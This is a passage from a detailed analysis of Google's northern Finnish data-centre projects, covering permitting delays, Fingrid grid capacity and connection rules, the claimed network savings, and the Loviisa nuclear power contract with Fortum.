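Vaala may have the tighter schedule, even though Google has not had to stop work there. Tuike's programme for the site was open for comments until 2 November 2026. At Muhos the company expected to need about 15 months between its programme and its report. At the same pace, the Vaala report would arrive around the start of 2028. LVV has now made clear that large-scale clearing must wait until the whole procedure ends, so Google would have less than two years to prepare the ground and finish the first building in 2029. Google knows the process by now and can speed up the studies, but heavy construction at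 Vaala in 2027 looks unlikely.

### What people in the area think

AFP visited Muhos shortly before LVV stopped the work, and The Express Tribune carried its story as *Finnish town braces for change from Google data centres* (2026). A 36-year-old farmer living a few kilometres from the site was "fairly positive" because the project would bring business and life to the area, but worried about how much energy it would use. A nurse hoped it would encourage young people to stay. The mayor, Kimmo Hinno, said it would completely change the municipality and expected thousands of construction workers, who would need housing and services.

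The clearing does not seem to have turned the municipality against the project. Two leading local politicians criticised Google's haste but still wanted the data centre, according to Kallio (2026), in *Muhoksen päättäjiltä ei heru Googlelle tyylipisteitä, mutta kunta haluaa yhä datakeskuksen*. They also thought residents had not turned against it. As supporters of the project, they are not neutral judges of public opinion, but there were few signs of local opposition earlier either. Apart from officials and company representatives, only eight people attended the public meeting on the EIA programme in October 2025, with another 26 online. In Kajaani, the area board for Vuolijoki, the district that includes Otanmäki, said residents were mainly in favour.

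Money is one reason for the support. Muhos has a €26 million land-use agreement with Tuike. Under such agreements, landowners normally help pay for the roads, pipes and services a new development needs. If Tuike pays the whole sum, Muhos will receive nearly €3,000 per resident, but it will have to spend much of that on the project's needs.

Google's secrecy caused more friction at the start. The company did not tell the northern municipalities its name for months, and Muhos's leaders nearly threw its representatives out of the town hall, according to Kallio's (2026) *Google tuli pohjoiseen niin salassa, että Muhoksen johto meinasi heittää yhtiön ulos*. Companies often hide their identity while buying land so that sellers do not raise the price, but here this also left councils negotiating with a company they could not investigate.

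### Money for communities and nature

Besides its four-year, €31 million fund for local projects, Google has promised to support restoring forests and wetlands. The fund is about 0.24% of the planned investment, but at nearly €8 million a year it is still a lot of money for small municipalities. Google decides what the fund pays for, whereas a council can spend tax revenue as it chooses.

Google's promised projects include shore saunas and swimming jetties in Muhos and Vaala, which divided opinion as soon as Google announced them. One reaction in *Googlen lupaamat rantasaunat ja uimalaiturit jakavat mielipiteitä Muhoksella ja Vaalassa* (Harjumaa, 2026) was that Google was just softening people up.

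Google's nature promises now have to make up for damage that it did not expect to be held responsible for when it made them. Google told the Guardian that it would plant trees on 130 hectares at Muhos, about 40% of the area it had cleared. Conservationists consider that too little. Planting can replace commercial forest within several decades, but it does much less to replace the older habitats that loggers felled in July, which were valuable because they had been left undisturbed.

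## Why the new data centres are in the north

Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala lack Hamina's seawater, but they are near large substations in a part of Finland that produces more electricity than it uses.

### Where Finland makes and uses its electricity

Finland uses about two-thirds of its electricity south of Tampere, a city some 160 km north of Helsinki, according to Fingrid's *Main grid development plan 2026–2035* (2025). Much of the generation is farther north. Northern rivers supply hydropower, and most wind farms are on the west coast. Fingrid expects many future wind farms to be built there too, as well as around Kemi and in Northern Ostrobothnia and Kainuu, the two regions where Google is building.

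The gap between electricity demand and generation is growing. Within three years, energy companies in the Helsinki area removed about 600 MW of generating capacity and decided to build more than 1,300 MW of electric boilers for district heating. Fingrid expects peak demand there to rise by around 2,000 MW as a result. Finland also lost its electricity imports from Russia in 2022.

By 2030 about 80% of Finland's generation will be in the centre and north of the country and about 60% of demand will be in the south, according to *Network impacts of locating demand closer to generation in Finland* (2026), a study for Google by the consultancy Baringa. The 80% probably refers to generating capacity rather than annual output, because Finland's nuclear plants, Loviisa and Olkiluoto, are both in the south, and Fingrid forecasts that nuclear power will supply about 30% of the country's output in 2030.

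### The bottleneck in central Finland

Power from the north travels south on 400-kilovolt (kV) lines, which have the highest voltage on the Finnish grid. Fingrid uses the term "cross-section" for a group of lines that together form a bottleneck. Cross-section Central Finland runs east from Kokkola on the west coast, passing north of Iisalmi, and five 400 kV lines cross it. Electricity from a wind farm near Oulu must pass through this bottleneck to reach Helsinki, but not to reach Google's three new sites, which are all north of it.

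A second bottleneck farther north, at the river Iijoki, separates Google's sites from Lapland and the northern links to Sweden. Fingrid finished one new line across it in 2025 and expects to finish another in 2027.

Finland is a single price area, so the wholesale price of electricity is the same in Oulu as in Helsinki. When the power lines running south are full, the price therefore does not rise in the south to discourage use there. Fingrid has to manage the congestion itself, for instance by paying a power plant in the south to produce more and one in the north to produce less. It recovers the cost through grid users' fees.

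Fingrid forecasts a need for six more power lines across Cross-section Central Finland by 2032. It is building three, due between 2026 and 2028. Whether it builds the others depends on which power plants and large electricity users go ahead.

### One gigawatt in the north or in the south

If a data centre drawing a steady 1 GW is built at Muhos instead of near Helsinki, the lines to the south carry 1 GW less power, whether the extra electricity comes from the north or the south. If northern wind farms supply it, a data centre at Muhos leaves the southward flow unchanged, while one near Helsinki raises it by 1 GW. If a plant in the south supplies it, a data centre near Helsinki leaves the flow unchanged, while one at Muhos reduces it by 1 GW.

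Building in the north reduces the need for new transmission lines. Fingrid says the 2,000 MW of extra peak demand around Helsinki will require at least two new 400 kV connections from the north. At that ratio, a 1 GW data centre in the same area would need about one more. Fingrid takes seven to eight years to plan and build such a line. It estimates that a data centre takes three to ten years, so the data centre could be ready before the line.

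Building in the north also reduces transmission losses. Power lines lose some energy as heat, and the loss rises with the square of the current. As an illustration, if lines carrying 3 GW lose 3% of it, or 90 MW, the same lines carrying 4 GW will lose about 160 MW. A new user drawing the extra gigawatt would therefore add about 70 MW of losses, or 7% of its consumption, compared with 3% for the first three gigawatts.

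A new 1 GW user has much the same effect on wholesale prices wherever it is in Finland, because the whole country is one price area. The choice of site mainly affects grid costs.

The north's advantage also shrinks when the wind drops. A data centre at Muhos would then use hydropower or imports that could otherwise go south, and any national shortage would be just as large as if the data centre were in the south. Fingrid warns that new users on the west coast will need enough lines to bring electricity in during calm periods. The same would eventually apply around Oulu and Kajaani if enough data centres moved there.

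The argument for building in the north does not apply to Hamina, which is on the southern coast. But Hamina is close to Loviisa, so it is a better place for new demand than most of the south.

### The substations near the sites

A substation connects lines to each other and changes the voltage. Fingrid's regional maps show a large one near each of the new sites.

| Google site | Nearby 400 kV substation | Fingrid's work there |
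|---|---|---|
| Kajaani (Otanmäki) | Vuolijoki | Main transformers modernised in 2026–2027 |
| Muhos | Pyhänselkä | New line from the Swedish border completed in 2025 |
| Vaala | Nuojuankangas, at Nuojua | New substation in 2026; new 400 kV lines in 2027 and 2030 |

Fingrid does not comment on individual customers in the plan, so the sites are matched to substations here by location. A line between Pyhänselkä and Nuojuankangas is also due to start running at 400 kV in 2026. In a statement Google published with its announcement, Vaala's mayor, Minna Kärkkäinen, described the municipality as a key point in the main grid.

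Fingrid had planned this grid work by December 2025, nine months before Google announced its investment, and some of it was already under way. Google is therefore making use of a grid that Fingrid was strengthening anyway, mainly to carry northern power south.

### How a large user gets a connection

A developer starts by sending Fingrid an enquiry with the location and expected power use. Fingrid assigns the project a connection point, studies what the grid there can supply, and agrees a connection method with the developer. The developer pays for the line from its site to the grid. Fingrid is responsible for other reinforcements, such as a new line across central Finland, and grid users share the cost.

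A developer can sign an ordinary connection agreement only once the local plan and building permit are in force and it has applied for any compulsory purchase of land needed for the connecting line. This stops speculative projects from tying up capacity, but a company may spend years on a large project without knowing whether it will get power.

Fingrid therefore created a conditional agreement that gives users of at least 250 MW a binding reservation of grid capacity at an earlier stage, as described in its *New conditional connection agreement model introduced to support grid connection* (2025). To sign one, the developer needs a completed environmental impact assessment, land for the site, and an environmental permit application under way. According to Fingrid's *Conditional connection agreement* (2025), the developer must also submit a plan for flexible consumption. It then has 14 days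 to pay a fixed fee, two years to obtain the environmental permit and an approved site plan, and at most four years to have a legally binding plan and construction permit in place.

On these terms, Google could not have signed either kind of agreement for its northern sites by early December 2026, because it had not finished the assessments. It may have other arrangements, since Fingrid introduced new connection principles in June 2026. But Google's announcement mentions only a partnership with Fingrid to find locations and a "grid friendly connection", not a signed agreement. The pause at Muhos and Kajaani may therefore be delaying the power supply as well as construction. The two buildings now planned at Muhos would draw an estimated 220–300 MW, so they may be too small even for the conditional option.

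Large data centres also have to meet technical requirements, set out in Fingrid's *Grid specifications for demand connections*, that applied immediately from 12 June 2026. Fingrid is concerned about brief voltage dips, such as those caused by lightning. A data centre may respond to a dip by switching to batteries to protect its servers, suddenly removing hundreds of megawatts of demand from the grid. The resulting surplus can disturb the grid more than the original fault did.

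### The limits in the south and the queue

In January 2025 Fingrid announced that it would temporarily restrict new industrial connections in southern Finland. MNI's *Southern Finland Faces Grid Connection Restrictions in 2025-27* (2025) reports that Fingrid did so because demand had grown unexpectedly fast, local power plants had closed and Russian imports had ended. No new consumption or grid batteries could connect in the affected area before 2027. In September Fingrid (2025) extended the limit to 2029, but only for batteries, so that homes and industry could have the available capacity. It expects a new power line to the south to be ready that year.

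Batteries compete with data centres for grid connections because they draw power when they charge, and developers can build them in two or three years. Battery owners lose little by building elsewhere, and Fingrid's grid still had room for several thousand megawatts of batteries, especially in Ostrobothnia and the north. Google's 94 MW battery near Kajaani is in an area where Fingrid wants such projects.

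Fingrid's restrictions in the south made the north more attractive, but they were probably not why Google chose it. Google's subsidiary published the EIA programme for Kajaani in June 2025, only five months after Fingrid announced the restrictions, and choosing a site and preparing such a programme usually takes longer. Google would also have needed a lot of long-term capacity, which was already scarce in the south.

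Few other developers have chosen the north. In its December 2025 plan, Fingrid reported about 70 GW of enquiries from new electricity users, almost five times Finland's peak consumption. About half were for data centres, mainly in the south. Data centre enquiries had nearly tripled by August 2026. Fingrid's Mikko Heikkilä told a panel in Vaasa that they had reached 100 GW (Kuikka, 2026, *Datakeskuksiin hurjat 100 GW:n alustavat kyselyt, paljastaa Fingrid Vaasassa*).

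Developers will never build most of these data centres, because an enquiry commits them to very little and the same company can ask about several sites. Signed agreements are a better guide. They came to 5 GW in August 2026, according to *Government Prepares New Grid Connection Priority Rules* (2026), an analysis by the Finnish law firm Borenius. If developers built all of those projects, Finland would use nearly 40% more electricity than in 2025.

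Even 5 GW is far more than Finland's data centres use today. In slides from June 2026, Jukka Manner, a networking professor at Aalto University, put current capacity at 285 MW, half of it Google's. Hamina would then have about 140 MW, and the 500–900 MW estimated from Google's budget would be roughly four to six times as much. Manner counted another 7.8 GW of planned data centres, of which about 2.4 GW had an investment decision or a known start date by the end of 2027.

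### Who should connect first

Fingrid now generally handles applications by how far a project has advanced, but it has no legal basis for ranking industrial users by importance. The government wants to change the Electricity Market Act to allow such ranking where demand exceeds capacity. Climate and environment minister Sari Multala has said the new rules could also encourage large users to locate closer to power plants.

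A planned Finnish law would end first-come grid priority for data centres of 10 MW or more unless they generate local power, according to *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (Udinmwen, 2026). The headline implies that the change has already happened, but the law was behind schedule in mid-November (Nikula, 2026, *Sähkön riittävyyttä turvaava laki on viivästymässä aikataulusta*). Later that month, a Kaleva editorial, *Kotitaloudet ovat pääsemässä ohituskaistalle sähköverkkoon* (2026), said the planned law would give households a fast lane to the grid and steer industry north.

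A rule based on location would favour Google's northern sites. A requirement for local generation could be harder for them to meet, because the Loviisa nuclear plant is hundreds of kilometres away, on the other side of the grid bottleneck. Borenius argued that the rules should treat industries equally and that prolonged uncertainty was already harming investment.

Fingrid has also proposed that data centres should be able to cut or shift 30% of their consumption during a grid fault, a power shortage or another exceptional situation. For a programme of 780 MW, that would be about 230 MW. If the proposal is adopted, the demand response that Google has offered to explore will be a condition of connecting to the grid.

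### Why Fingrid welcomed the sites

In Google's press release, Fingrid's chief executive, Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, welcomed the three northern projects and said they could grow there because the north, where electricity production dominates, has significant grid capacity for new consumption. She said sites at strong points in the grid help Fingrid keep the costs of a growing electricity system competitive and reduce its environmental impact.

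Sihvonen-Punkka's remarks appeared in a customer's press release, not an independent review, but Fingrid had made the same case before. In its December 2025 plan, it said that placing production and consumption closer together allows more and faster connections and reduces losses, and it listed steering the location of projects as one way to connect more customers. Her remarks are good evidence that these sites suit the grid better than sites near Helsinki would. She did not say how much power Fingrid could supply at each site, and supplying the 2.3–3.2 GW that the three might eventually need would be much harder than supplying the first few buildings.

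### The €520 million saving

Baringa estimated that locating 1 GW of new baseload demand (demand that runs steadily day and night) in the Oulu–Kajaani area instead of near Helsinki, starting in 2030, would reduce network costs by about €520 million over 20 years. The savings would come from less congestion, lower losses and less spending on new lines. Google commissioned the study, and Baringa published it on the day of the investment announcement.

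Frances and Vens, writing for Google, called this "savings to energy consumers". This goes beyond network costs, but it is a reasonable inference because grid users eventually pay those costs through their fees. But the consumers who benefit include factories, offices and the data centre itself. A 1 GW data centre would use almost a tenth of Finland's electricity, so it would receive almost a tenth of the saving if it were divided in proportion to use.

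A saving of €520 million, spread evenly over 20 years, is €26 million a year. Finland used 83 TWh of electricity in 2024, so the saving is about €0.31 per megawatt-hour, or 0.7% of that year's average wholesale price of €46. A household using 5 MWh a year would save about €1.60. If consumption rises to 160 TWh by 2035, as in Fingrid's high-growth forecast, the saving falls to €0.16 per megawatt-hour.

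This division would understate the annual saving if the €520 million is a present value, which gives less weight to later savings. At a 5% discount rate, the total would correspond to about €42 million a year, or €0.50 per megawatt-hour, which is still small for a household.

The saving looks larger relative to the data centre's own consumption, at about €3 per megawatt-hour. It is also a noticeable sum for Fingrid, which invested about €1.5 billion in the main grid between 2020 and 2024, or €300 million a year.

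Several assumptions could change the result:

- **The southern site.** Helsinki is one of the hardest places in Finland to supply, so a southern site near a nuclear plant would probably show a smaller gap. Helsinki is still a fair comparison for the many developers who want to build in the south.
- **Wind power.** In Fingrid's forecasts for 2035, wind farms produce either 53 or 95 TWh a year. With less wind there would be less surplus in the north and less congestion to avoid.
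- **New lines.** Northern demand saves money on a line only if Fingrid can cancel or postpone it. Three of the six new lines across central Finland are already under construction.
- **Size.** The first gigawatt in the north uses surplus power. A third gigawatt might need new lines of its own, so multiplying €520 million by three would probably overstate the benefit.

Google's programme is also likely to be smaller than 1 GW, and part of it is at Hamina. If 500 MW were in the north and the saving scaled with capacity, Google would save about €13 million a year.

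The study's €520 million figure compares building the data centres in the north with building them in the south. Google's press release says its northern sites reduce new grid investments and help lower overall system costs. That is true compared with building the same data centres near Helsinki, but the figure is not evidence that Finns will pay less than if Google built nothing.

Baringa also found that well-located demand could pay about €20 million a year more in network charges than it costs to connect, which would reduce what other users pay for the grid. This result depends on those charges, which Fingrid is revising. Fingrid plans to decide on a new structure by the end of 2026 and introduce it in early 2029, according to its *Impact assessment report on the reform of the main grid tariff structure*.

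Neither result includes the effect of 1 GW of extra demand on the wholesale price of electricity. At 2024 consumption, a rise of €0.31 per megawatt-hour would cost buyers €26 million a year, as much as the northern location saves.

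## The Loviisa nuclear contract

The Loviisa nuclear power plant, which is nearly 50 years old, will be Google's largest source of contracted electricity in Finland. It was the country's first nuclear plant and still supplies about a tenth of Finland's electricity. Fortum will continue to run the plant, and Google is not buying a stake in it. The contract clearly improves Fortum's finances, but the evidence that it keeps the plant open is weaker.

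### The plant

The Loviisa plant is on the south-eastern coast, about 100 km from Helsinki and 55 km from Google's data centre at Hamina. About 580 Fortum employees and nearly 100 people from other companies work there. The plant has two Soviet-designed pressurised water reactors, which started up in 1977 and 1980. Water under high pressure carries heat from the reactor core to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbines.

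The two reactors generated 7.9 TWh in 2025, nearly as much as the Helsinki metropolitan area uses, according to Fortum's *Preparations underway for major modernisation projects at Loviisa Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). They were available 89.4% of the time, slightly below the company's target.

For most of its life, the plant relied mainly on Russian fuel. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fortum ordered a new type of fuel from the American company Westinghouse. It began loading the fuel into the second reactor in 2024. Fortum (2026) said that a large portion of the plant's fuel would be Western after the 2026 maintenance outage. The French company Framatome is also to develop an entirely European fuel for such reactors, under an agreement it reached in April 2026 with Fortum and three other energy companies from Europe.

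### How much electricity Google is buying

Google will buy up to 50% of the plant's capacity from 2030 to 2049, after starting with a smaller amount in 2028. The timing roughly follows the original closing dates of the two reactors, the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. Fortum's licence lasts until the end of 2050, a year after the contract ends.

Half of the plant's current 1,014 MW capacity is 507 MW. Fortum is replacing turbine parts, which will add about 38 MW by 2028, and it expects the Google contract to make a further 10 MW possible. That would bring the plant to 1,062 MW and Google's half to 531 MW. At the reactors' 2025 availability, Google would receive about 4.2 TWh a year, or about 60% of what 780 MW of data centres would use at full capacity.

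Google may take less than half of the plant's output, since the contract is for "up to" half. Fortum has not said who decides whether Google takes the full half, or whether Google must pay for electricity it does not take. It has also not said what happens when a reactor stops for its annual refuelling. If Google has bought a share of whatever the plant generates, it will have to find other electricity during those weeks. If it has bought a fixed quantity, Fortum will have to supply the difference, which it could do from its hydropower plants or the market.

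### How the contract works across the grid

As with Google's wind contracts, no dedicated cable will link the plant to the data centres. Fortum's chief executive, Markus Rauramo, said that all the plant's electricity goes into the grid, according to Demokraatti's *Fortumin Rauramo iloitsee Googlen investoinnista* (2026). Most of the electricity that physically reaches the Muhos data centre will come from northern rivers and wind farms, while Loviisa's output will mostly serve users in the south.

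A contract like this can be physical or financial, and Google and Fortum have not said which form they chose. In a physical contract, Fortum sells the electricity to Google at an agreed price, and the companies that keep the market's accounts credit Google with that amount of electricity in each trading period. In a financial contract, Google and Fortum each trade at the market price, then settle the difference between that and the agreed price. For example, if the agreed price is €60 per megawatt-hour and the market price is €35, Google pays €35 for its electricity and another €25 to Fortum. If the market price is €90, Google pays €90 and Fortum gives it €30 back. In both cases, Google pays and Fortum receives €60 overall.

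Both forms work well within Finland because the whole country is one price area. Google's Swedish wind contract, by contrast, crossed price areas. A fixed price for Swedish power gives a Finnish data centre little protection when electricity is cheap in northern Sweden and expensive in Finland.

Loviisa also suits data centres because its output is steady. With a wind contract of the same annual size, Google would have to sell surplus electricity on windy days, when prices are low, and buy extra on calm days, when prices are high.

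The contract fixes a price and allocates risk. It does not give Google's servers a special claim on electricity during a shortage or increase the capacity of the power lines between south and north. Whether it also affects how much electricity Finland has depends on what Fortum would have done without it.

### What each company gains

Google gets a predictable price for 22 years and low-carbon electricity at all hours, which neither wind nor solar power can provide alone. It takes on the risk that market prices will fall. If the market price were €10 below the contract price for a whole year, Google would overpay by about €42 million, which is very little compared with Alphabet's capital spending. Google can also cite the contract when Finns ask where the electricity will come from. Ruth Porat said it was the company's first nuclear deal outside the United States, Lehto reported.

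Fortum gets steady revenue in a market where prices vary widely. The average market price in the areas where it sells power rose from €26.40 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter of 2025 to €53.10 a year later. Over the same period, the price Fortum received fell slightly, from €48.10 to €44.90, according to a transcript of its half-year investor call published by Stock Alarm (2026). One reason for the difference was hedging, or selling much of the output in advance at agreed prices, which protected Fortum when prices were low and cost it money when they were high.

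Most of this protection covers only the next few years. At the end of September, Fortum had hedged about 70% of its Nordic sales for 2027 and 45% for 2028, both at about €42 per megawatt-hour, according to Fortum's *Financial outlook* (2026). At the end of 2025, it had hedged about 19% of its expected output for the next ten years, and it wants to have more than 25% hedged by the end of 2028.

The Google contract could get it there almost by itself. Fortum's own plants normally generate about 47 TWh a year, or 470 TWh in ten years. From 2029 to 2038, Google would buy roughly 38 TWh, about 8% of that total. If Fortum's other long-term contracts stay at their present level, the share sold under all such contracts would rise to about 27%.

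### What the price might be

Fortum has given one clue to the undisclosed price. It expects the contract to raise its return on net assets, a measure of annual profit relative to the capital in the business, by about 1.4 percentage points once Google is buying half the capacity. The return was 11.0% in the year to June 2026 and Fortum's target is 14%, so the contract would close almost half the gap.

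The gain is worth roughly €125 million a year, or about €30 for each megawatt-hour sold to Google. Fortum's comparable operating profit, which excludes one-off items, was €924 million in 2025, and its profit for the first half of 2026 was €50 million higher than a year earlier. That makes about €974 million for the twelve months to June 2026. At a return of 11.0%, this profit implies net assets of about €8.9 billion, and the gain is an extra 1.4% of that.

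If Fortum compared the contract with selling the same electricity at €30–45 per megawatt-hour, Google would be paying about €60–75. Its annual bill would be €250–310 million, more than the €200 million implied by an illustrative price of €50. These estimates use rounded figures and could be well off. The return also includes some profits from companies that Fortum only partly owns. More importantly, Fortum has not said what it compared the contract with. If it assumed that Loviisa would otherwise close, the €125 million would be the whole plant's profit, and the price could be much closer to the market price.

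The first reading seems more likely. Fortum presented the 1.4 points alongside its current 11.0%, which already includes Loviisa's profits, and Rauramo said the deal improved the returns of "existing nuclear assets". Fortum also said the contract differed from its usual hedges because it reflected long-term value to the customer rather than short-term market pricing. That is hard to explain unless Google is paying above the market price.

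Investors evidently thought the terms were good. Fortum's shares rose 15.5% on the day, the largest gain of any share in Europe, to their highest in four and a half years. Assuming an illustrative price of €20 before the announcement, the rise would have added about €2.8 billion to the value of the company's roughly 900 million shares. An extra €125 million a year would total only about €2 billion after tax over 20 years, and its present value would be lower because most of the money would arrive years later. So investors were probably also pricing in a chance that Fortum would sign similar contracts for its other nuclear and hydropower plants.

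Fortum's next quarterly report, on 28 October, did little to settle the matter. Ålandstidningen's *Oväntat låg vinst för kraftbjässen Fortum* (2026) called the result unexpectedly weak, although sales beat expectations. Comparable operating profit rose from €97 million to €102 million, according to Quartr's *Fortum (FORTUM) investor relations material* (2026), an AI-written summary. dpa-AFX's *Fortum Oyj Bottom Line Drops In Q3* (2026) reported that net profit fell to €31 million. These results do not reflect the Google contract, which brings in no revenue until 2028. Fortum will update its ten-year hedging figure in its full-year results in February 2027. A rise of several percentage points would confirm roughly how much electricity Google has committed to buy, but not the price.

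### Would Loviisa have closed without Google?

Additionality is the extent to which a contract causes electricity to be generated that otherwise would not be. Fortum says Loviisa could not continue beyond 2030 without its lifetime extension programme. That is probably true, since old reactors need new equipment to keep meeting safety requirements. But Google's contract is additional only if Fortum would have dropped the programme, or cut it back, without Google's money.

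Fortum had been preparing for years to run the Loviisa plant until 2050, although Frances and Vens's phrase "keeping this clean energy asset online" makes the contract sound like a rescue. Fortum applied for the licence in March 2022, when it estimated that the work would cost about €1 billion. The government granted the licence in February 2023, citing the security of Finland's electricity supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Fortum granted licence extension for Loviisa*. Rauramo welcomed the decision without saying that the extension depended on finding a large customer.

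Fortum then ordered the new turbine parts from Doosan Škoda Power, a Czech manufacturer. The plant's head, Sasu Valkamo, called this Fortum's first significant investment in preparation for the extension. Doosan Škoda is replacing the housings and internal parts of eight low-pressure turbines, which extract the last useful energy from the steam. The new parts get more electricity from the same reactor heat. They account for the whole 38 MW uprate and raise the plant's expected output over the new licence period from 170 to 177 TWh, according to World Nuclear News' *Contract for refurbishment of Loviisa turbines*. Demokraatti presented the uprate as part of the agreement with Google, but Fortum's release describes it as already planned.

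Spending on the plant rose from about €50 million in 2024 to €70 million in 2025, and the company scheduled several major modernisation projects for the outage that began weeks before the Google announcement. These investments and the agreement with Framatome suggest that the company did not seriously expect to close the reactors in 2030. A new nuclear fuel takes years to develop and license, and the company has no other reactors of this type that could use it.

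About 80% of the projects and €700 million of the spending still had no investment decision when Fortum signed with Google. A licence allows a company to run a reactor but does not oblige it to. Between 2015 and 2020, when electricity prices were low and upgrades were hard to justify, owners in Sweden permanently closed four reactors early. Rauramo told reporters that Loviisa's operation until 2050 was now confirmed both financially and by contract, which it had not been before.

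The remaining work costs €700 million, or about €4 per megawatt-hour when spread over 177 TWh. If Fortum spent it all at the start and wanted a 7% annual return over 20 years, the cost would be about €8 per megawatt-hour. At a market price of €42, that leaves €34–38 for fuel, staff, waste and other running costs. Reactors whose owners paid for their construction long ago can usually run on less, so the extension looks profitable at the prices Fortum now gets. It probably would not be profitable at €26, the average in the weak spring quarter of 2025, and Fortum could not rule out years of such prices.

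The contract protects Fortum against that outcome for only half the plant. Fortum is evidently willing to leave the other half exposed to the market or sell it to someone else. It could also have looked for another buyer for Google's half. On the half-year call, before the deal, Rauramo described demand from various industrial sectors as robust.

The contract had not visibly accelerated Fortum's investment by late October. Fortum put its committed capital spending for 2026–2030 at about €2 billion in both its half-year call and its October report. This suggests that Fortum had not been holding back a large set of projects until Google signed, but it is weak evidence because the figure is rounded and the company always said it would decide on the projects one at a time.

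The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed alternative. It uses the reactors' availability in 2025 and counts both planned uprates.

| What Fortum would have done without Google | Extra electricity due to the contract |
|---|---|
| Run both reactors until 2050, with the 38 MW uprate | About 0.08 TWh a year |
| Run both until 2040, then close them | About 0.08 TWh a year until 2040, then 8.3 TWh |
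| Run only one reactor after 2030 | About 4.2 TWh a year |
| Close both by the end of 2030 | About 8.3 TWh a year |

The 0.08 TWh in the first row comes from the new 10 MW uprate, which is expected but not committed. The uprate is the only extra capacity at Loviisa that Fortum attributes to the contract, and its output is about 2% of what Google plans to buy.

The contract would add as much electricity on average as Google buys only if there was about a 50% chance that both reactors would have closed by 2030 without it. The licence, the turbine order and the fuel agreements make that very hard to believe. If the chance was 10%, the contract would add about 0.9 TWh a year on average, roughly a fifth of Google's purchase. Without the contract, closure around 2040 is more plausible than closure in 2030, because Fortum could have done the urgent work and put off the rest until it knew where prices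 were going. The contract lasts until 2049, which makes closure around 2040 much less likely, and this may be its most useful effect on supply.

Google's 2025 agreement to buy electricity from Duane Arnold, a reactor in Iowa, has a stronger claim to additionality. That reactor closed in 2020, and its owner, NextEra, plans to restart it. Loviisa never stopped operating, so even if Google did save it from closure, the Loviisa contract preserves electricity that Finns already use, while the data centres will add new demand.

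Google energy director Aris Karcanias made a narrower and more convincing case for the deal. He said that supporting Loviisa would avoid straining the grid by losing so much capacity in southern Finland. The south is short of generation, so losing 1,000 MW there would do more harm than losing it in the north. But Google can be credited with this benefit, too, only to the extent that Loviisa was at risk.

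### New reactors at Loviisa

New reactors would be a much stronger response to the extra demand. The memorandum between Google and Fortum is meant to ensure that new low-carbon generation accompanies growing demand for AI, according to World Nuclear News' *Google signs up for electricity from Finnish nuclear power plant*. It cannot ensure this because it does not commit anyone to build anything.

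Fortum has acquired 300 hectares at Loviisa, enough for several reactors, and has applied to the Swedish government's nuclear programme. According to Quartr's *Fortum (FORTUM) Status Update summary*, Fortum's study of new nuclear power found that building several reactors improves the economics, because they share costs and builders learn from the first one.

Fortum has set demanding conditions for going ahead, including excellent project execution and an agreement on who pays if costs overrun. These conditions reflect the problems with Finland's most recent reactor, Olkiluoto 3, a 1,600 MW unit on the west coast. Builders started work in 2005 and planned to finish in 2009, but the reactor did not begin regular production until 2023, after its owner and suppliers had spent an estimated €11 billion. Governments can take on part of the risk of overruns with cheap loans or a guaranteed electricity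 price.

Fortum also wants customers under contract before it builds. At Olkiluoto 3's cost of about €7 million per megawatt, a 1,000 MW reactor would cost €7 billion. Paying that back over 40 years at 7% would take about €67 per megawatt-hour before fuel and staff costs, compared with the €42 at which Fortum is hedging its output now. Even the €60–75 that Google may be paying for electricity from the old reactors would do little more than cover construction. A customer for a new reactor would have to pay considerably more, or Fortum would have to build much more cheaply.

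Co-investors are essential because Fortum could not borrow enough alone. At the end of September it had net debt of €1.8 billion, about 1.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Rauramo told investors in the half-year call that this ratio should not go above 2.5. On the same earnings, that leaves room for about €1.4 billion of extra debt, a fifth of the illustrative reactor's cost.

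Even if Google soon agreed to be a customer or co-investor, a new reactor at Loviisa would be unlikely to run before the second half of the 2030s. The first new data centres will have to rely on existing plants and whatever wind, solar and storage capacity developers can build in the meantime.

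## Electricity supply and prices

Once Google takes its full half of Loviisa's output, the plant will provide about 70% of the electricity the company has under contract in Finland, and wind farms will provide the rest. Google has also contracted a battery and offered to explore using less power when electricity is in short supply.

### The wind contracts

The 629 MW of wind power in the September announcement is the total for all Google's Finnish wind contracts. The Next Web's *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* treated the whole figure as capacity Google was adding through Valorem and Suomen Hyötytuuli. Those two companies' farms have about 239 MW between them, or 38% of the total. Both farms have been running since spring 2025, so even that capacity was not new in September.

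The older contracts include 190 MW from three wind farms, Google's first such deals in Finland, according to the company's *New wind in Finland*. They also include 130 MW from the Mutkalampi wind farm, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Neoen building 30MW BESS to support Finland’s wind energy growth*. The remaining 70 MW or so must come from contracts that Google did not list individually in September.

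The yield depends on the farm and the weather. Suomen Hyötytuuli expects about 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh, thousandths of a terawatt-hour) a year from each megawatt at Alajoki-Peuralinna. Vattenfall's figures for Piiparinmäki, a 211 MW farm near Kajaani, work out at about 3.3 GWh. Turbines across Finland produced less in the first part of 2026, averaging 2,241 MW out of 9,405 MW installed, according to *The data centre boom in Finland and its grid implications* (Manner, 2026). That is 24% of capacity, or 2.1 GWh per megawatt over a full year. Google's 629 MW should therefore generate between 1.3 and 2.1 TWh a year. The calculations below use 1.75 TWh, of which the two farms in the announcement provide about 0.66 TWh.

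Valorem's contract is "pay-as-produced", according to the company's release on energy-pedia. Google pays for whatever the turbines generate, whenever they generate it, and has to find other electricity when they stand still. The contract lasts ten years, so it will probably end in the mid-2030s, about 15 years before the Loviisa contract.

Both wind companies are working with Google on ancillary services, the quick adjustments that Fingrid buys to keep supply and demand equal from second to second. A wind farm can cut its output within seconds when the grid has too much power, but it can raise output only if the wind is blowing and the operator has been holding some turbines back. These services therefore do not help in calm weather.

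Google's wind contracts already supply more electricity than its Finnish servers use. *Datakeskusten faktat ja fiktiot* (Pervilä and Kangasharju, 2026), a report by two computer scientists at the University of Helsinki, puts Hamina's actual draw in 2025 at about 80 MW. It divides the national total of 285 MW into 80 MW each for Google and for Nebius in Mäntsälä, 72 MW for centres that rent out space, and 51 MW for private ones. Manner attributed half of that total, about 140 MW, to Google, but may have been counting Nebius's site as well. At 80 MW, Hamina uses 0.7 TWh a year, which leaves about 1 TWh of contracted wind power for the new data centres.

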